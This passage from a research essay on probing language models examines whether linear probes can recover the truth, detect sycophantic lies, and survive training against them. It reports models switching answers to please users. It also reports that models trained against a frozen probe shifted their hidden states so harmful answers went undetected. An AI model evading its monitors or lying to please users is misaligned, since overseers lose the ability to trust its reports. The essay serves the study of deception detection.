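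A probe could still recover the truth from the later layers, too. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on the correct answers to Bob's prompts, it reached an AUROC of 0.862 at the final layer, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. Like that of Jayabahu's mixed probe, its training data included labels from contexts where the model was untruthful.

Probes trained on Bob's answers in his contexts didn't simply follow the model's output on Alice's prompts either. The middle layers therefore seem to carry both the correct answer and the result of Bob's rule, whichever name is in the prompt. A probe trained on Alice's answers finds the truth there because her labels are correct, and nothing in the experiment requires the model to mark one of the two answers as true. Fine-tuning may also have made both answers unusually easy to find. Mallen and colleagues caution that it probably overwrote some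 of the model's natural circuitry, and that the two characters' answers didn't have to share space with much other knowledge.

They also built a detector that learns what Alice's easy questions normally look like inside the model and flags anything unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, noticed that such a detector could succeed just by detecting that the name wasn't Alice. They replaced each name with a set of 16 and tested on names that the detector hadn't seen. Detection got worse or stayed the same on every task except modular addition. No detector worked for all models and tasks, and on some datasets the models never learned Bob's errors.

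This shortcut undermines the detector but not the truth probes. Every prompt in their test contains the name Bob, so the name can't help a probe rank true statements above false ones.

### Answers the model rejects

Outside such games, truth and the model's view of it usually agree without anyone arranging it. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for the exceptions. Four models answered mathematics questions and questions about film actors eight times each. Lu kept one right and one wrong answer per question, asked the model whether each was correct, and discarded pairs with an unsure judgment. This gives four groups:

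| | Model accepts the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

The model's judgment here is a second answer, about its first one. The probes read the hidden state at the end of the first answer, before the model has seen the request to judge it. A direction from the average of group D to the average of group A looks like a correctness probe, but it is the sum of two directions, one for correctness and one for the model's judgment:

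μ_A − μ_D = ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] + ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

Comparing groups B and C shows which part dominates. If correctness dominates, right answers that the model rejects should score higher than wrong answers that it accepts. After the early layers, Lu usually found that the accepted wrong answers scored higher. In Lu's model of the hidden state, the order depends only on which of the two components is larger, as in the two-feature example.

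The correctness direction, once isolated, did not transfer between mathematics and film. It scored below chance both ways in all four models, whereas the judgment direction ranked the answers as expected each time. A probe can therefore transfer well to a new subject because it reads the model's opinion. These results don't show how often an ordinary correctness probe would be misled, because they come from questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong and judges confidently both times.

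### What the training data must contain

For a yes-or-no question, truth and answer can combine in four ways, and truthful contexts supply only the two in which they match. Adding a third combination is enough to separate the truth and answer directions if the two features have additive effects on the hidden state. If μ(truth, answer) is the average hidden state of a group, then μ(yes, no) − μ(no, no) gives the truth direction, because only the truth changes, and μ(yes, yes) − μ(yes, no) gives the answer direction. The fourth group can be used to check whether the truth direction is the same for both model answers.

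There have to be enough disagreements for both training and testing. If the labels agree on a share p of the examples, collecting n disagreements takes about n / (1 − p) examples. Collecting 25 disagreements takes about 500 examples when the labels agree 95% of the time and 2,500 when they agree 99% of the time. At Gemma's error rate of 1.04% on three-digit sums, it would take about 2,400 sums.

Any other feature that a probe could detect instead of the truth also has to vary independently of the truth. In these experiments, those features included the output letter, the direction of the rule and the model's assessment of its own answer.

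This is a problem for lie detectors because the missing groups consist of lies. Jayabahu notes that developers may have no labelled examples of lies from a model they haven't caught lying, and offers no way to identify a truth probe without them. Honest mistakes also make the two labels differ, and the addition experiments relied on them, but a probe trained on mistakes might not work on lies.

Reading an earlier layer, as Mallen and colleagues did, avoids the need for such examples only if a probe trained on truthful data can learn to read the truth there. When the instructed Gemma model had to compute the bit, none of the seven layers that Jayabahu sampled would have worked for the ally-only probe. It scored between 0.374 and 0.551 at all of them, even though the mixed probe was perfect from layer 24 on.

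## What alignment says about trusting an answer

A developer who finds that a ground-truth probe and an output probe are nearly perpendicular might decide to distrust the model's answers. The reasoning would go like this:

1. A probe can read the correct answer from the hidden state.
2. The model's answer depends on other directions in that state.
3. The model's answer can therefore differ from what the model holds to be true.

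Each step needs its own evidence, and the angle between the probes provides little of it.

### From low alignment to distrust

To show that the correct answer is decodable, researchers have to score the ground-truth probe on held-out questions that the model gets wrong, and check that the probe isn't relying on the wording. Even then, they are assuming that the model treats the decodable answer as correct. The best support for this assumption comes from the model's behaviour without a probe. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B did better on the BBQ age questions once it could answer freely.

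Showing that the answer depends on other directions requires a steering experiment. Moving the hidden state along the output probe's directions should change the answer, while moving it along the part of the ground-truth directions perpendicular to them should not. KAPPA provides evidence for the first prediction on multiple-choice questions. In Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B, however, steering along either probe's direction had no effect on abstention, so the low cosines there are between two directions that may not control the answer.

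Ying and colleagues found some evidence that a direction can distinguish true statements from false ones without helping the model answer correctly. They trained a probe on many kinds of statements together to find a general truth direction. They then removed the general directions from the hidden states and trained new probes on one kind of statement at a time to find specific directions. They steered Llama 3.1 8B along both kinds of direction on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along the specific directions raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7%.

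These effects were small, and smallest on the questions where the model had favoured the wrong answer, which are the ones that matter for deciding when to distrust it. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction is a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. They also note that their general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which could explain why it did harm on purely factual questions.

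Even good evidence for both premises would show only that the answer can differ from what the model holds, not how often it does. An alignment score doesn't measure reliability, because if a model represents the truth and its own answer along perpendicular directions, the cosine between perfect probes is zero whether the model is right 60% or 99% of the time.

### Four combinations

What an alignment score implies depends on how well the ground-truth probe works.

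| | High alignment | Low alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer decodes well** | Both probes read much the same directions. If the model still makes many errors, a misplaced cut-off is a likely cause. | The model may have the correct answer and fail to give it. Noisy probes and cues in the text are the main alternatives. |
| **Correct answer decodes poorly** | The ground-truth probe may largely repeat the model's answer, including its errors. | The ground-truth probe may be mostly noise, which would produce both the large angle and many disagreements. |

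"High" and "low" alignment here are relative to the alignment between two probes trained on the same label, because noise alone can put such probes 75° apart.

When probes decode the correct answer poorly, high alignment means only that the model's answers agree with a poor internal reading. It is not a reason to trust those answers, even when it is reported as a match between the answers and the model's internal knowledge. On MMLU-STEM, for example, the ground-truth probes reproduced most of the models' mistakes.

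High alignment with good decodability isn't a guarantee either, because two probes with the same directions can still have different cut-offs.

### One answer at a time

Alignment is a property of a pair of probes trained on a particular dataset. If the angle between them is 85°, it is 85° for every question, so it can't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Disagreement between the ground-truth probe and the model can help, because it is measured separately for each answer.

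The figures that Park and colleagues report for Qwen 2.5 7B on TruthfulQA show how much. The model was right on 58.8% of the questions, the ground-truth probe on 80.1%, and the two chose the same option on 61.8%. Let a be the percentage of questions that only the probe gets right, and b the percentage that only the model gets right. As in the earlier bounds for multiple-choice questions,

a − b = 80.1 − 58.8 = 21.3

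and

a + b ≤ 100 − 61.8 = 38.2

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 2b ≤ 16.9, so b is between 0 and 8.45. The model and the probe are both right on 58.8 − b per cent of all questions, which is between 50.35% and 58.8%. Dividing by the share on which they agree gives the model's accuracy there:

50.35 / 61.8 = 81% to 58.8 / 61.8 = 95%

When the probe and the model disagree, the model is right on at most 8.45 / 38.2 = 22% of the questions. The same calculation gives the probe's accuracy.

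| | Share of questions | Model right | Probe right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same option | 61.8% | 81–95% | 81–95% |
| Different options | 38.2% | 0–22% | 56–78% |

Agreement therefore separates answers that are usually right from answers that are usually wrong, but it hardly does so on MMLU-STEM. By the same calculation, Qwen's accuracy there is 67% to 73% when the probe agrees, compared with 65.2% overall.

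The bounds for TruthfulQA don't depend on the probe's input. A classifier that used only the wording of the options would give the same bounds if it were as accurate as the probe and agreed with the model as often. So a disagreement can be a good reason to distrust the model's answer even if the model has no hidden knowledge of the correct one.

The 81% and 22% figures depend on the questions being like those the probe was trained on. Suppose that on a new set of questions the model is still right 58.8% of the time, but the probe picks one of the four options at random. The model would then be right 58.8% of the time whether or not the probe agreed, so the check would be useless. The original figures are also uncertain because the test set may contain only 276 different questions. If so, sampling error could move the 81% by about six points and the 22% by about eight.

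A user with a probe this accurate could also just take the probe's answer every time and be right on 80.1% of the questions. Comparing it with the model's answer is useful for finding questions on which both are likely to be right, but the user might find them just as well from the model's own confidence. A fair test would take the 61.8% of questions on which the model is most confident and check whether its accuracy there is lower than on the questions where the two answers match.

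### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Training a model further can also change how useful a probe is. Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model that follows instructions. Ying and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of several models and found that probes trained on other kinds of truth were worse at detecting sycophantic lies in the chat versions.

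To collect such lies, they asked a model science and mathematics questions from MMLU and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a message in which the user gave a biography claiming expertise and stated a preferred answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. For comparison, they used the same question and biography with a user who preferred the model's original answer. Llama 3.3 70B switched on 8.5% of the questions.

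The label in this dataset is whether the model departs from its own earlier answer, which may have been wrong. Some switches may be honest changes of mind, since it is reasonable for an unsure model to defer to an expert, and the 70B model did switch more often when it was less confident. Ying and colleagues found similar results when they kept only cases where the model had been confident and, separately, only cases where its first answer had been correct. This makes honest changes of mind a less likely explanation.

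Probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic and facts about fictional worlds had an AUROC of 0.74 on the sycophantic lies in the base versions of both the 70B and the 8B Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. The directions of the sycophancy probes were also less similar to those of the other truth probes after post-training.

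The finding depends on regularisation, the penalty that discourages a probe from using large weights. In Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B, the loss of alignment appeared only when Ying and colleagues set this penalty to 1, not at 0.0001, the value they chose for their main probes. The detailed results behind the Llama comparison also use a penalty of 1. A strong penalty makes it harder for a probe to rely on directions along which the hidden states vary little, because using those directions requires large weights. For the Qwen models at least, post-training may have changed which directions a heavily penalised probe can use, without separating sycophancy from other kinds of lying more generally.

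Ying and colleagues propose that the change in geometry may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. Their comparison can't establish this, because post-training changes both the geometry and the behaviour, and neither change has to cause the other. They also compare truth probes only with each other, not with output probes.

Anyone who checks a chat model's answers with a probe trained on plain facts has little protection against answers that the model has changed to please the user, because the probe's AUROC on them is about 0.6. A probe trained on every kind of statement, including the sycophantic ones, did well on all of them. The information was therefore still available in the chat model, but finding it took labelled examples of sycophancy.

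### Training a model against its probe

If a probe can detect dishonest answers, developers could also train the model to lower the probe's reading. But the model might keep answering dishonestly and change its hidden states so that the probe no longer detects it, which would leave the developers without that check.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this for harmful and for dishonest answers. At each training step, the model writes answers, and a probe scores the hidden state h at every token. A positive score z(h) means harmful or dishonest. The training then adjusts the model to reduce

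L = average of max(0, 1 + z(h)) + β × KL

The first term is zero once every token scores −1 or lower. The second, weighted by β, measures how far the model's probabilities on ordinary requests have moved from the original model's.

In one version, the researchers kept the probe frozen. The probe's term in the loss fell to zero, but the harmfulness of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40. The hidden states for harmful and harmless answers had shifted together across the probe's cut-off, so the probe classified both as harmless. A new probe trained on the resulting models separated the two groups about as well as before.

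In another version, the researchers updated the probe after every training step, using the same labelled texts but the model's current hidden states. This did change the model's behaviour. They trained Qwen3 14B for honesty and tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes that flags a token if any probe in the set does. Its scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same.

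Probes trained from scratch on the final models could also still detect both properties. Their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values before training. Over the same period, the updated harmfulness probes had turned by up to about 90°, though some of this may be noise in the probes. Two probes for the same property can therefore be almost perpendicular and work about equally well, each on the model it was trained on.

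These readability tests are less demanding than they look. The main one uses texts from existing datasets, so it shows only that the trained model still represents those texts as harmful or dishonest. A model that had learned to disguise its own dishonest answers could still pass. On MASK, where the model lies under pressure, new probes reached only 0.69 to 0.72, but probes had reached only 0.73 before training, so there was little performance to lose. The training was also short, at 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, and longer training might produce more evasion.

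An earlier experiment by Wehner and Fritz also found that probes could still detect a property, in this case toxicity, after training. They had Gemma 3 1B write five replies to each prompt, used probe scores to choose a preferred and a rejected reply, and trained the model on these pairs. New probes then detected toxicity with an AUROC of 0.926 when one probe had scored the replies and 0.992 when ten had. After training on pairs chosen by a text classifier, the AUROC was 0.770. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing pairs by probe score rewards the model for keeping the features that the probes detect. However, they ran each condition only once, and only 11% to 15% of replies to their 100 test prompts were still toxic after training, so the AUROCs could be very imprecise if they come from a test set of similar size.

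Researchers disagree about whether developers should train on probe scores. In *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, Nanda (2026) describes the main objection, that tools for reading a model's internals should serve as an independent test and lose their value if training optimises against them. Nanda replies that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that how much this damages probes is an empirical question.

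He expected regular retraining of the probe to be especially harmful, because it could produce models whose hidden states are hard to probe at all. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* offers some evidence against this. When the researchers discarded the probe and trained a new one after every step, the best layer still gave an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. However, only in that version did some later layers become harder to probe.

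### Probes as a check in practice

Probes have several advantages as a check on answers. A probe needs only a few multiplications on a hidden state that the model has already computed, and it can flag an answer before the model has written it. It can sometimes carry over to related tasks, as the arithmetic error detectors did from plain sums to equations in word problems. It also doesn't need many labels. When Park and colleagues trained their probes on a tenth of the data, KAPPA still improved on the unmodified model in every setting they tried.

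The objection is that these advantages depend on labels, access to the weights and stable conditions, and the people who most need a check often lack all three. Someone who sends questions to a company's model over the internet can't read its hidden states, so the company would have to run the probe and report the result. Someone with thousands of labelled questions may not need a probe, because they could use the labels to fine-tune the model instead, which closed most of the gap on number comparisons. If nobody knows the correct answers, there are no labels for training a ground-truth probe.

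Researchers usually get around the lack of labels by training the probe on questions with known answers and applying it to the others. This worked fairly well when Mallen and colleagues went from easy to hard questions of the same kind, but Park and colleagues' probes mostly transferred poorly between benchmarks. Ying and colleagues recommend making the training data as varied as possible, and warn that the probe may still miss new kinds of deception. Nanda writes that he doesn't trust any lie detectors.

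Without labels, a user can still measure how often the probe and the model agree. If agreement fell from 61.8% to 45% on new questions, something would have changed, but the user couldn't tell whether the model or the probe had got worse. Steady agreement wouldn't prove that either was accurate, because both could be making the same mistakes.

A probe is therefore most useful as a check on narrow, repetitive tasks, where the questions stay similar and someone can verify a sample of the answers. If the model is right on about 22% of the disagreements, verifying about 260 of them would measure that rate to within five percentage points. Collecting that many would take about 690 questions at the TruthfulQA rate of disagreement.
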